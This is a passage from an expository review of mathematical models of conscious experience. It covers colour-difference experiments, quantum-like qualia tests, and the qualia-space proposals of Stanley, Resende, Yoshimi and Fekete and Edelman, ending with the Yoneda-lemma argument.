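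*P*(choose 1) = Φ( [*f*(|ψ₀ − ψ₁|) − *f*(|ψ₀ − ψ₂|)] / σ )

Here ψ₀ is the perceived lightness of the middle grey, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the perceived lightnesses of the other two greys, σ is the amount of random noise, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The function *f* converts a difference in perceived lightness into how different the two greys look. It is a straight line if small differences add up to large ones, and it flattens out if there are diminishing returns. The researchers also estimate the perceived lightnesses from the answers, so an unevenly spaced lightness scale cannot by itself be mistaken for diminishing returns.

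In *Proximity matters*, a commentary on the experiment, Brainard reported that the flattening model predicted held-out answers substantially better than the straight-line one. He found the test compelling because it counted against Riemannian models in general, not just one formula. But he noted that it assumes the shortest route between two greys runs through other greys, which is plausible but unproven. He also noted that the analysis pooled everyone's answers, so each person's colour space might still be Riemannian even though the pooled data are not.

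Online participants also use uncalibrated screens in uncontrolled lighting. Stark, Turton and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 34 students, one of whom they excluded (*Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, 2024). The monitor could not display the darkest greys accurately, so they analysed only the triads with a middle grey of 50 or more. The proportions choosing each side correlated at 0.93 with those from the online study. A model using the standard lightness scale predicted 63.0% of held-out answers. Fitting a perceptual scale raised this to 65.1%, and also allowing for diminishing returns raised it to 66.4%. The last improvement narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.061), so the laboratory study is only modest evidence on its own. However, the curve it produced was close to the online one.

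A defender of additive distances can also attribute the apparent diminishing returns to noise. No participant compared a large difference with a sum of small ones. Flattening *f* changes how reliably people pick the larger of two differences, but not which one is larger, so the evidence for diminishing returns consists of error rates. The model assumes that σ is the same for large and small differences. If large differences are noisier, people would make more errors with them even if distances add up. The laboratory participants also learned after each trial whether they had chosen "correctly" according to a standard colour formula, which may have taught them to judge by something other than how the greys looked.

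### A transformed distance

Even if diminishing returns are real, they do not violate any of the three rules for a metric. The triangle inequality allows three greys in a row where neighbours are 1 apart and the outer two are 1.41 apart. Taking the square root of every distance in a metric space gives another metric. So the defender can give up Riemannian geometry and keep a transformed distance. Researchers have proposed logarithms, power laws and sine functions for this transformation.

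One transformation will probably not work for all colours. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack tested one line of colours from green to pink and another from blue to orange. Their 755 online participants each judged 60 triads. Allowing for diminishing returns improved the predictions on both lines, but a function fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on where the colours are as well as how far apart they are. A more complicated formula might still work, perhaps one that transforms the response of each type of cone separately, but two lines are too few to test it.

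*The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) keeps the metric and uses it to define hue, saturation and lightness. It defines the grey axis, for example, as the set of colours closest to black, one on each surface of equal lightness, which is possible only if the space is not Riemannian. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research formalizes definitions essential to understanding color perception* (2026) quotes Bujack's conclusion that these qualities reflect the metric itself rather than culture or learning. This does not follow, because culture or learning could have shaped the metric. Colour categories, at least, seem to influence judgements of large differences more than small ones, according to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*.

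Over shorter distances, a metric describes colour well. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, asked eight people to change a colour until it looked notably different from one of 35 reference colours. These differences were roughly ten times the smallest difference people can detect. Around each reference colour, the colours that did not look notably different formed a rough ellipsoid, and the ellipsoids changed smoothly from one colour to the next. Some people's ellipsoids were about four times as wide as other people's, but people largely agreed about where the ellipsoids were bigger (median correlation 0.82). The experiment did not test whether several such steps add up to one large difference.

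### Weaker structures

A defender of quality spaces need not insist on a metric. *Categorical colour geometry* (2019) describes geometries that use only which colours lie between which others. It also points out that mixing lights already gives colour the structure of a vector space, in which one can compare the sizes of two differences only if they are parallel. For example, it makes sense to say that one step from red towards green is twice another, but not that it is bigger than a step from blue towards yellow.

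Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, tested for a structure of this kind by asking people to set the colour midway between two others. By Varignon's theorem, the midpoints of the four sides of any quadrilateral form a parallelogram. The lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides therefore cross halfway along each, so people who set the midpoints of those two lines should choose the same colour both times. Whether they did depended on the mental representation they used to judge similarity. Their settings fitted the geometry when they thought of colours in terms of opposites, such as red and green. This supports the reply from context, but it also means that colour may have different geometries under different instructions.

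Kleiner and Ludwig argue against metric structure on separate grounds, which do not depend on how well it fits people's judgements.

### Qualities without an exact position

*Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021), by the philosopher Andrew Lee, represents experiences as regions instead of points because colours at the edge of vision look imprecise. An apple may look crimson when someone looks straight at it and merely red when it is at the edge of her vision. If a point represented the second experience, it would be the same as seeing some specific red clearly, and it isn't. Lee instead represents merely red as a large region that contains the small region for crimson. Overlapping regions also help him model Goodman's puzzle about matching, because the region for each colour in a series can overlap with the next even though the first and last do not.

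The defender might say that the apple looks a specific shade even at the edge of vision, and that the person just can't tell which. Similarity judgements alone seem unlikely to settle this, since both accounts predict that her answers will vary. Another reply accepts the regions and defines distances between them. The Hausdorff distance, a standard measure in mathematics, is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. It obeys all the rules for a metric if each region includes its boundary.

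Suppose that shades lie along a line, with crimson from 1 to 2, merely red from 0 to 5 and a specific orange from 4 to 5. The Hausdorff distance from crimson to merely red is 3, because the shade at 5 is 3 away from the nearest crimson. The distance from crimson to orange is also 3. But crimson differs from merely red in precision and from orange in shade, and Lee's framework treats precision and shade as separate kinds of similarity. His argument therefore does not exclude a metric, but it suggests that a single distance leaves out this distinction.

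The ellipsoids that Koenderink and colleagues measured are instead regions of physical colours that do not look notably different from a reference colour. Each of those colours could still produce a perfectly precise experience.

### Can judging an experience change it?

Tsuchiya and colleagues' quantum-like qualia hypothesis holds that judging or attending to a quality can change it, and that some qualities have no definite value beforehand. The models so far, whether they treat qualities as points or regions, assume instead that qualities are already there before anyone judges them. Under the hypothesis, an experience at the edge of attention might be neither definitely red nor definitely orange until the person considers its colour. The hypothesis borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, which physicists developed for properties that measurement affects, but it does not require quantum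 physics to play any special role in the brain.

One consequence is that the order of judgements should matter. In the simplest version of the model, each colour is an axis, and an arrow represents the person's state. Seeing a colour projects the arrow onto that colour's axis, and the squared length that remains after two projections gives the similarity. Suppose that the arrow starts 20° from the red axis and 50° from the orange axis, with 30° between the axes. Then

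red first: cos² 20° × cos² 30° ≈ 0.66
orange first: cos² 50° × cos² 30° ≈ 0.31

Epping and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional quantum model to their ratings of nine colours. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, it did better than ordinary spatial models with parameters added for asymmetry. This is the most direct test of the hypothesis on a sensory quality so far, but it does not show that colours lack definite values. In the simple version above, the term for the angle between the colours is the same in both orders, and only the term for the first colour changes, so a symmetric similarity multiplied by a bias for the first colour would give the same numbers.

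Stronger tests use inequalities that must hold if every quality has a definite value. Suppose people briefly see objects that vary in colour, shape and position, and report only two of the three on each trial. If all three have definite values that do not depend on which two a person reports, then

*p*(red) − *p*(red, circle) − *p*(red, left) + *p*(circle, left) ≥ 0.

The left side cannot be negative, because it equals the probability that an object looks red but neither circular nor on the left, plus the probability that it looks circular and on the left but not red. Bruza and colleagues found a violation in 2023 when people judged whether faces looked trustworthy, dominant and intelligent. But people may infer these traits rather than experience them directly, and Tsuchiya and colleagues accept that colour, size or location would make a better test. When they wrote in April 2025, almost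 nobody had tested qualities in this way.

Another test uses figures that seem to flip between two interpretations, such as a drawing of a cube. Let *p*₁₂ be the probability that someone sees the figure differently at times 1 and 2, and define *p*₂₃ and *p*₁₃ similarly. A figure that looks different at times 1 and 3 must have changed between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, so *p*₁₃ cannot exceed *p*₁₂ + *p*₂₃. This is a triangle inequality for moments in time. Atmanspacher and Filk proposed the experiment in 2010. Asano and colleagues reported a violation of a related inequality with ambiguous figures in 2014, and Waddup and colleagues found violations in decisions, rather than perception, in 2023.

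Tsuchiya and colleagues also suggest asking people repeatedly about a colour that is slowly changing. If the hypothesis is right, asking more often could slow the change in what they see. In 2016, Yearsley and Pothos found a similar effect in people's opinions about whether a suspect was guilty.

Someone who defends definite points can reply to all of these experiments that one question influenced the answer to another. Someone who has just judged a face to be dominant may find it less trustworthy, even if both impressions were definite before she was asked. Such direct influences can violate the inequalities without any quantum-like indefiniteness, and researchers have developed statistical methods to allow for them. Attention might also move an experience from one definite point in a quality space to another. An experiment could rule out points altogether only if it found a violation too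 large for such influences to explain.

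## What did Stanley, Yoshimi, and Fekete and Edelman propose?

Psychologists build quality spaces from people's judgements, and each space covers a small part of one sense. From 1999 onwards, a few authors instead asked what form a space for the whole of experience could take, and argued for an answer with little or no data. The mathematician Richard Stanley proposed a shape for the space of all possible experiences. Jeff Yoshimi, of the University of California, Merced, left the shape open and asked how the brain determines a person's position in the space. Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman argued that an experience corresponds to a path through many brain states rather than to a single state. The example of a tone that slowly grows louder shows how much these proposals differ.

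### Stanley's cone

Stanley's 1999 paper *Qualia Space* concludes that qualia space is a "closed pointed cone in an infinite dimensional separable real topological vector space" (quoted in Yoshimi 2011, *Phenomenology and connectionism*). Each term adds a condition, and most of the conditions have a fairly simple interpretation in terms of experience.

In a *real vector space*, one can add any two points and multiply any point by a real number. A *cone* is a part of such a space that contains every positive multiple of each of its points, so it consists of rays that spread out from zero. Multiplying is naturally interpreted as changing the intensity of an experience. If *x* is the experience of a soft tone, then 2*x* is the experience of the same tone twice as loud. As the tone grows louder, the experience moves outwards along a ray, and as the tone fades, it moves back towards zero, the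 tip of the cone, which represents no experience.

*Pointed* means that the cone contains no complete line through its tip, so if a nonzero *x* is in the cone, −*x* is not. An experience can therefore fade to nothing, but no opposite experience can cancel it out. This seems right for loudness, since no two experiences of sound combine to give silence. It is less obvious for pleasure and pain, which people often treat as opposites. The cone would have to give them separate rays, so that someone who felt both at once would have a mixed experience rather than a neutral one.

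*Closed* means that the cone includes its edges. If a sequence of experiences approaches a limit, the limit is in the space too. The sequence *x*, *x*/2, *x*/4 and so on approaches zero, so the tip of the cone belongs to the space.

The vector space is *topological* because it has a notion of nearness, and adding and scaling are continuous, so a slight change in a tone or its intensity changes the result only slightly. But nearness does not specify distances, so one can compare the sizes of two changes only when they are parallel, as with mixtures of lights.

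*Separable* means that some list of points, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space, as fractions do on the number line. *Infinite-dimensional* means that no finite set of independent values is enough to pick out a point. One way to motivate infinite dimensions is to count the values needed to describe an experience. A single patch of colour needs three, and a scene needs three for each patch that can vary separately. If there is no limit to how finely some possible mind could divide up a scene, there is no limit to the number of values.

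The condition about multiplying is the most open to doubt. Suppose that Fechner's logarithmic law is true, and that a tone has 100 times the intensity of the faintest audible sound. Doubling the sensation would take a sound 10,000 times as intense as the faintest, not 200 times, because log 10,000 is twice log 100. The cone requires "twice the experience" to mean something, though it doesn't require that doubling the sound produce it. Fechner's law gives the phrase a meaning only if we assume equal steps. Yoshimi suggests that multiplication might correspond to intensity, but adds that none of this is obvious.

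Even if loudness can be doubled, the experience may not stay on its ray. A tone that keeps getting louder eventually hurts, and pain is a different quality, so the whole experience would follow a curve through the cone. A ray also has no end, but there is presumably a loudest tone that a human can hear, so the cone makes sense only as an idealisation that covers possible minds as well as actual ones.

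Adding experiences raises a similar difficulty. The sum of seeing red and tasting something sour could be doing both at once, but it is hard to say what the sum of seeing red and seeing green in the same place would be. Only a convex cone contains the sum of every two of its points, so calling the space a cone doesn't settle which experiences combine. The shape also doesn't determine which brain states go with which points.

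### Resende's space of concepts

Resende (2022), in *Qualia as physical measurements*, also describes a space of all qualities, whoever has them. He gives this space a topology whose open sets are concepts, but he does not use multiplication or addition. The concept "Alice's red", for example, is the set of all Alice's experiences that have some redness. Resende takes the idea from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1929 that a pure concept is the meaning two minds must share to understand each other.

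Resende argues that concepts behave like open sets because people have to form and apply them with finite resources. Suppose "loud" covers every loudness above some level, but not that level itself. A listener who checks carefully enough can confirm that a tone above that level is loud, but no amount of checking will settle the matter for a tone exactly at that level. Resende also requires that qualities that fall under exactly the same concepts be the same quality, and that every logically consistent way of answering yes or no to all the concepts correspond to some quality. A space that meets both requirements is called *sober*.

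Resende combines experiences in sequence ("red and then blue") or as alternatives ("either red or blue"), rather than adding them. His space also has a zero, but it is an "impossible quale" rather than the absence of experience. It stands for combinations that nobody could have, such as one of Alice's experiences followed immediately by one of Bob's. He also gives every quality a time-reversed partner, and suggests that love might in this sense undo anger. He calls the suggestion naive and says he included time reversal partly for mathematical convenience, so there is reason to doubt that this part of the structure belongs to experience.

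Resende's most ambitious claim is that every quality is a physical measurement and vice versa, so the puzzles of consciousness and quantum measurement are the same. His evidence is that the same mathematics suits both. This is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because things as different as hues and the hours on a clock can share a structure.

### Yoshimi's two spaces

Yoshimi began by observing that Edmund Husserl and Paul Churchland, philosophers who otherwise have little in common, both study a system by asking what it could do as well as what it does. Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it), described the rules that any coherent stream of experience must follow. Churchland, who thinks the mind is nothing more than the brain, describes thought as movement through spaces of possible brain activity.

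Yoshimi therefore defines one space for each side. *B* is the space of possible brain states. The possible activity of a network of *n* neurons, each with a firing rate between 0 and 1, forms a solid cube in *n* dimensions. For two neurons the cube is a square, and for a brain of 100 billion neurons it has 100 billion dimensions. A brain structure is a set of neurons and the strengths of the connections between them, and *B* combines the cubes of all possible structures.

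*C* is the space of possible conscious states. A point in *C* is everything a person is aware of at a moment. Yoshimi's example is seeing his computer, thinking about what he is writing, hearing a conversation nearby and feeling some pain in his joints. This makes *C* much larger than a space such as the hue circle, where a point is one quality. Yoshimi says its structure is largely unstudied. It may be a metric space, because typing feels more like typing with an itchy foot than like skydiving. But he notes that two tones can match a third without matching each other, as Goodman observed of colours. Either *C* itself has a looser structure than numbers do, or only people's judgements about *C* do.

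*Supervenience* connects the spaces. It means that two people cannot differ in their mental states without also differing in their brain states. If it holds, each brain state goes with at most one conscious state, so a function *f* maps brain states to conscious states. Some brain states, such as those in coma or dreamless sleep, go with no conscious state, so *f* applies only to a part of *B*, which Yoshimi labels *B*′.

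Yoshimi argues against treating *B* and *C* as the same space, because every change in the brain, however small, would then be a change in experience. Benjamin Libet and colleagues found in 1967 that people reported a sensation only when electrical stimulation of the cortex exceeded a certain threshold. Weaker stimulation changed the brain without changing anything the subjects could report. This suggests that *f* maps many brain states to one conscious state, although the subjects' experience could have changed without their noticing.

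Supervenience is compatible with most views about mind and matter, which Yoshimi counts as a virtue. A materialist can accept it, and so can a dualist who thinks that brain states reliably produce states of a separate mind. It excludes only views on which the same brain state can occur with different experiences. Yoshimi's example is Descartes's soul connected to the body by an unstable pineal gland.

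### From neural activity to a stream of experience

Yoshimi wanted to show that restrictions on how brain activity can unfold also restrict experience. He asks the reader to imagine a machine with an electrode on every neuron, which could force a network through any sequence of states. Left to itself, the network can follow only a tiny fraction of these sequences, and that fraction makes up its *phase portrait*.

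Yoshimi illustrates this with a network of two neurons. In isolation, its activity always spirals in to one resting point. He then gives the network an environment in which two objects pass by at regular intervals and stimulate the neurons. The wiring stays the same, but the activity now moves in loops, because each object pulls it away from the resting point and it drifts back afterwards. Unlike the spirals, the loops can cross one another, because the network's next state now depends on where the objects are as well as on its current state.

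An even simpler network can follow a growing tone through the whole argument. Let *x* and *y* be the activity of two neurons and *s* the strength of the sound, all between 0 and 1. At each step,

new *x* = ½*x* + ½*s*
new *y* = old *x*

The first neuron moves halfway towards the current strength of the sound, and the second copies what the first was doing one step earlier. Suppose that *f* depends only on *x*. Below 0.1 the experience is silence, from 0.1 up to 0.6 it is a soft tone, and from 0.6 upwards it is a loud one. A growing sound then has these effects:

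| Step | Sound *s* | *x* | *y* | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silence |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | soft |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | soft |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.25 | soft |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 | loud |

Yoshimi's derivation has five steps, which look like this for the toy network:

1. The network's structure determines which states it can be in, here the points of a square.
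2. The structure and the environment together determine which paths it can take through those states. In permanent silence, *x* halves at each step, so a network that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a growing sound, it takes the path in the table.
3. Applying *f* to the possible states gives the possible experiences, which are silence, a soft tone and a loud tone.
4. Applying *f* to each path gives a possible stream of experience. In permanent silence the tone can only fade, from loud to soft to nothing. With a growing sound it can also swell.
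5. Some streams are therefore impossible. Silence can never turn into a loud tone in a single step, even if the sound is as strong as possible, because an *x* below 0.1 can rise only to something below 0.55.

The last result is a law about experience that follows entirely from facts about neurons and the function *f*. But laws about experience alone would be incomplete. For example, an *x* of 0.4 and an *x* of 0.15 are both experienced as a soft tone. In permanent silence, 0.4 falls to 0.2, which is still a soft tone, whereas 0.15 falls to 0.075, which is silence. The same experience can therefore lead to different ones, and only the neural state determines which. This can happen whenever *f* maps many brain states to one conscious state, as Yoshimi thinks it does.

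Husserl reached similar restrictions by starting from experience. In Yoshimi's example, a man who knows that the walls of his house are white walks in and finds them orange. Given what he knows, he has to be surprised, so he can't have a stream of experience in which he sees orange walls and feels no surprise. Yoshimi suggests that researchers could work with the restrictions set by the brain, which are easier to measure, though he doesn't claim that they allow exactly the same streams as a person's knowledge does.

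The function *f* remains almost entirely unspecified. The toy network uses a made-up *f*, and the result about silence depends on where the boundaries are. If *f* gave every waking brain state the same experience, the five steps would still be valid but would reveal almost nothing. In 2011 Yoshimi knew of no research into what the real function is, and he lists questions about it that he cannot answer, including whether it is continuous. For the growing tone, the question is whether a smooth rise in neural activity makes the tone swell smoothly or jump from soft to loud.

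His more practical suggestion is to look for smaller functions, such as one from the visual cortex to visual experience. Churchland, for example, identifies colour experiences with the activity of certain triples of cells. Staring at a strong colour tires those cells, and in 2005 he predicted that people could use this to push them into states they never normally reach, and see impossibly dark blues and greens that seem to glow.

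Yoshimi also tries to argue from experience to the brain. Husserl held that nobody has the same total experience twice, because the past that affects it keeps growing. If he was right, no brain state that produces experience ever recurs, since the same brain state would produce the same experience. But the same experience does not require the same brain state, so a person can see the same red again without any part of her brain returning to an earlier state.

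Yoshimi's spaces are hard to combine with Stanley's cone. If *f* is smooth, the space of experiences one brain can have cannot have more dimensions than the brain has neurons, and if firing rates have a maximum, intensity presumably does too. So an infinite-dimensional cone with no outer limit could describe only all possible minds together, and only if there is no limit on their size.

### Why a momentary state might not be enough

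Yoshimi assumes that the state of a brain at an instant determines what its owner experiences at that instant. Fekete and Edelman (2011), in *Towards a computational theory of experience*, reject this assumption, which they find behind many theories of the mind. They set out conditions for explaining experience as a kind of computation. Moyal and Edelman, in *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness*, single out two of these conditions, which they call Inherence and Structure.

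*Inherence* means that whatever explains an experience must belong to the system itself, not to someone else's interpretation of it. A pattern of voltages in a computer can stand for the loudness of a tone or for a letter of the alphabet, depending on the convention programmers chose. But a person can hear a tone without anyone interpreting her brain. *Structure* means that the system's own organisation must match the structure of experience, above all the differences between qualities.

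Fekete and Edelman argue that a list of the activities of neurons at one instant fails such conditions, partly because it relies on inactive neurons. Suppose that one neuron responds to soft tones, one to medium tones and one to loud tones. A loud tone then produces the activity (0, 0, 1). Only the third neuron is active, but the pattern stands for "loud" only because of the two zeros, and it is strange for inactive neurons to determine what an experience is like. If a surgeon removed those two neurons, the activity at that instant would be the same, but the list would be just (1), which could stand for anything.

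Their other objection is that the space of all such lists is homogeneous, with no structure of its own. In the example, (0, 0, 1) is √2 away from both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so in the cube a loud tone is no closer to a medium tone than to a soft one. But when a tone grows louder, the activity passes from the first neuron to the second and then to the third, so the system's path through the cube has the order of loudness that the cube itself lacks.

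A defender of momentary states has two good replies. Silent neurons make a difference, because other neurons would behave differently if the silent ones fired. Real neurons also have overlapping responses. If soft, medium and loud tones produced (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1), the loud tone would be about 0.87 from the medium one and 1.41 from the soft one, which is the right order. But the first reply appeals to what would happen next, so it goes beyond the instant. The second assumes that straight-line distance in the cube is the distance that matters to the system, but the theorist chose that measure.

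Wiring presents a similar problem for Yoshimi. Under his definition of *B*, two brains with the same number of neurons have the same cube, even if their connections are entirely different. The same firing pattern would be the same point in both, so *f* would give both brains the same experience. Yoshimi acknowledges that different structures can share a space, and says a more refined representation will be necessary. For Fekete and Edelman, differences in wiring matter because they change the paths activity can follow.

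A growing tone and a fading tone both pass through a moderate loudness, and at that moment a person can often hear which way the tone is going. Fekete and Edelman can say that the two paths differ, but Yoshimi can say that the momentary states differ too, because a brain keeps traces of its recent past. In the toy network, the second neuron keeps this trace. While the sound grows, *x* is larger than *y* (0.43 against 0.25 at the third step). After a long steady sound stops, *x* is smaller than *y* (0.4 against 0.8 at the first step). So the example doesn't rule out an account based on momentary states. The objection about homogeneous space is more serious, because a trace of the past is just one more number in the list.

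### Trajectories and similarity

Fekete and Edelman conclude that an experience is a *trajectory*, a path through the space of a system's possible activity over some period. In *Being in Time*, an abstract of his work with Fekete, Edelman (2012) adds that the system's whole history, probably on several timescales, shapes the turn the trajectory is taking now.

Similarity then depends on the *trajectory space*, which Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019) describe in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)* as the set of all trajectories of a given duration that a system can follow in its current condition. If every trajectory is possible, the trajectories fill the space evenly, and nothing about the system separates one region from another. Moyal and Edelman compare this to the molecules of a gas in a container, whose joint movements have no interesting structure and so, on this theory, produce no experience.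 If the system can follow only some trajectories, the space has gaps, and the trajectories may form separate clusters or surround a hole.

Clusters and holes are topological features. They are supposed to capture similarity because a trajectory can change gradually into any other in its cluster through trajectories the system can produce, but not into one in a different cluster. If a system's responses to pure hues formed a ring around a hole, the hole would show that hues are ordered in a circle rather than along a line.

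Real recordings give a finite number of trajectories, and a finite set of points is disconnected until someone decides which ones to join. The usual solution is *persistent homology*, which looks for features that survive over a range of scales. Suppose that a system responds to tones with six trajectories, which are alike except that their activity peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and that we join any two whose peaks are no more than *r* apart. When *r* is below 0.1, all six are separate. At 0.1 they form two clusters, one for soft tones and one for loud tones, which stay separate until *r* reaches 0.4. Since the two clusters persist over a wide range of *r*, they are probably a real feature of the system and not an accident of the scale.

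This method gives only a crude measure of similarity. The trajectories that peak at 0.1 and 0.3 join at the same scale as those that peak at 0.1 and 0.2, because the one at 0.2 connects them. A tone that can have any loudness is even harder to handle, because its trajectories form one continuous cluster. Topology cannot separate the soft end from the loud end or indicate how far apart they are, so distances are needed to capture the difference.

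But distances are difficult to reconcile with Inherence. Even the joining procedure starts from a distance between trajectories, which in practice a researcher supplies. One researcher might compare two trajectories by their peaks and another by their average separation, and they could find different clusters in the same brain. The theory needs a distance that the system itself determines. It also needs a duration for the trajectories and a way to decide which neurons belong to the system.

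Fekete and Edelman also use the trajectory space to measure how rich a system's experience can be, which they call its *representational capacity*. In 2010, Fekete ranked conditions such as degrees of arousal by the complexity of their trajectories, and measured the capacity of each by the topological complexity of its trajectory space. Capacity is low when all the neurons fire together, because the activity then varies in only one way. It is also low when they fire independently, because the trajectories fill the space evenly. Fekete and colleagues had already reported in 2009 that arousal increases the representational capacity of cortical tissue. This provides some evidence for the theory's account of how rich experience is, but not for its account of which qualities experience contains.

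A comment posted under Edelman's abstract raises the more basic objection that a dance is just the movements that make it up, but a feeling does not seem to be the sum of anything the brain does. Even a perfect match between distinctions in feeling and distinctions in neural activity would not explain why the activity feels like anything. Fekete and Edelman would answer that on their theory the trajectory is the experience, so there is nothing further for it to cause. However, a structural match alone cannot establish that the two are identical.

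### Dynamical Emergence Theory

Fekete and Edelman revised the theory with Roy Moyal in 2019 and renamed it Dynamical Emergence Theory. They still hold that an experience is a trajectory, but one that runs through *macrostates*, which are large groups of physical states, rather than through the physical states themselves. One reason they give is that if there is a smallest difference between qualities (a just noticeable difference), a continuous range of neural activity contains more distinctions than experience does. In the revised theory, two physically different systems can have the same experience if their macrostates have the same structure, whereas the earlier theory required only that their trajectory spaces be topologically equivalent.

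Inherence requires that the system itself determine how its states are grouped, since an observer could group them in any number of ways. Moyal and colleagues look for a grouping whose boundaries the dynamics preserve, and Moyal and Edelman add that each group, or macrostate, should predict the next as well as possible. The toy network's division into silence, soft and loud fails this test. In permanent silence, a soft tone sometimes leads to another soft tone and sometimes to silence, depending on the exact value of *x*. If the boundaries are instead at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, every state in the top group moves to the second group at the next step, every state in the second to the third, and every state in the third to the bottom group, where it stays. The current group is then enough to predict all later ones. On the revised theory, a growing tone would be a movement up through groups of this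 kind.

However, these boundaries work only in silence. Once a tone begins, the next state depends on the tone as well as on *x*, and we can no longer use the same groups to predict one another. So a brain's macrostates may change with its environment, or they may have to include part of it.

Macrostates also conflict with Goodman and Yoshimi's observation that two tones can both match a third without matching each other. This could not happen if tones sound the same when they belong to one macrostate and macrostates do not overlap. Moyal and colleagues could reply that people sometimes fail to notice the difference between neighbouring macrostates. But then a just noticeable difference would no longer mark a boundary between macrostates, and they would lose part of their reason for introducing macrostates.

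The revised theory separates three measures. Representational capacity still describes everything the system could experience in its current condition. The *amount* of experience is the topological complexity of the trajectory the system is actually following. The *nature* of the experience is the geometry of that trajectory, according to Moyal and Edelman. This deals with the problem of the continuous tone, because geometry, unlike topology, can distinguish soft from loud. But they acknowledge that comparing the natures of two experiences requires a metric, which they don't supply, so the theory's explanation of similarity is still incomplete.

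Moyal and Edelman predict that simple stimuli will produce about the same amount of experience in a given person, and that the experiences will differ mainly in their nature. If steady tones count as simple, a loud tone is a different experience from a soft one but not a larger one. In Stanley's cone, by contrast, the louder tone is a multiple of the softer one.

They propose to estimate all three measures from recordings of electrical activity on the scalp (EEG) while people rest, look at plain colours or look at complex scenes. Capacity should vary with how alert a person is, and the nature of the experience with what she is looking at. A theorem that Floris Takens proved in 1981 gives the proposal some support. It shows that, under certain conditions, a long enough series of measurements of just one variable can reveal the topology of a whole system. But it does not guarantee that this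 reconstruction preserves the system's geometry, which the theory needs to account for similarity.

Moyal and colleagues also claim that Inherence and Structure are together sufficient for experience, so any physical system with the right macrostates would have experiences. They exclude ordinary digital computers because, they argue, the states of these computers represent things only by convention. A critic could answer that a computer's circuits have their own dynamics, whatever programmers take them to mean, and that the theory should apply the same test to those dynamics as to neurons.

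The table compares the proposals, leaving aside how anyone could test one against another.

| Proposal | Domain | Structure | Link to the brain | Link to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | All possible experiences | Closed pointed cone in an infinite-dimensional vector space | None in the cone itself | None in the cone itself |
| Resende | All qualities, whoever has them | Sober topology with concepts as open sets, plus sequence and alternatives | Brains are one place where concepts leave a physical record | No measuring procedure |
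| Yoshimi | Everything a person is aware of at a moment | Open; perhaps a metric or vector space | Function from momentary brain states to conscious states | Predictions in both directions, once someone knows the function |
| Fekete and Edelman | Trajectories of activity over some period | Clusters and holes in the space of possible trajectories | The trajectory is the experience | Topology of recorded activity, so far for arousal |
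| Dynamical Emergence Theory (Moyal and colleagues) | Trajectories through macrostates | Topology for the amount of experience, geometry for its nature | Macrostates emerge from neural activity | Proposed EEG measures; no metric yet for comparing natures |

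## Is a quality fixed by its relations to other qualities or by its own inner structure?

Clark defines orange by its place among the other colours, whereas Fekete and Edelman look for the structure of an experience in the activity of a single system. These ideas lead to different accounts of why red is the quality it is. Red may be nothing but its similarities to and differences from other qualities. Or it may have a hidden structure of its own, and resemble orange because orange has a similar one. A third possibility is that no structure captures redness completely.

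### The Yoneda argument

Supporters of the relational account have used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the relations between them. *A relational approach to consciousness* (Tsuchiya and Saigo, 2021) applies the Yoneda lemma, a central result of category theory, to experience.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from *a* to *b* and an arrow from *b* to *c* combine into an arrow from *a* to *c*. By the Yoneda lemma, if every object in the category relates to *a* in the same way as to *b*, then *a* and *b* are isomorphic, so no relation in the category distinguishes them.

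Tsuchiya and Saigo use the reds of a sunset, a crayon and a glass of wine as an example. An arrow between two of these reds means that they look nearly the same. If someone finds all three nearly the same, there are arrows between every pair, so the reds are isomorphic. If someone can easily tell them apart, there are no arrows between them, and they are three different objects. But arrows in a category must combine, so that an arrow from A to B and one from B to C give an arrow from A to C. Near matches break this rule, because two colours can each nearly match a third without nearly matching each other. Tsuchiya and Saigo point out that a more general kind of category can represent degrees of similarity instead.

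Distances are one way to measure degrees of similarity, and three colours are enough to show how the argument works for them. Suppose that red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue 2, and red and blue 2.5:

| | Distance to red | Distance to orange | Distance to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

Each row is one colour's list of distances. The distance between two lists is the largest difference between them in any column. The lists for red and orange differ by 1, 1 and 0.5, so the distance between them is 1, the same as between the colours. The largest difference is 2 for orange and blue and 2.5 for red and blue, so the lists reproduce all the original distances. This works in every metric space, because the two colours' own columns always give the distance between them, and the triangle inequality prevents any other column from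 giving more.

If judgements violate the triangle inequality, the lists no longer reproduce them. For example, if three items have pairwise dissimilarities of 2, 3 and 9, the two items that are 2 apart have the lists (0, 2, 9) and (2, 0, 3), whose largest entry-by-entry difference is 6 instead of 2. Asymmetric judgements are less of a problem, because a version of the argument works with one-way distances.

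The lemma determines a thing's position in a given structure, but not what occupies that position. Three villages that are 1, 2 and 2.5 kilometres apart have the same lists as the three colours, so the lemma doesn't support the structuralist claim that a quality is only its place. The lists also depend on labels, because each number in red's list is a distance to a particular colour, and the list describes red only to someone who already knows which colour each column stands for. Without the labels, the three lists above still differ, but all the hues on an evenly spaced circle would have the same numbers.

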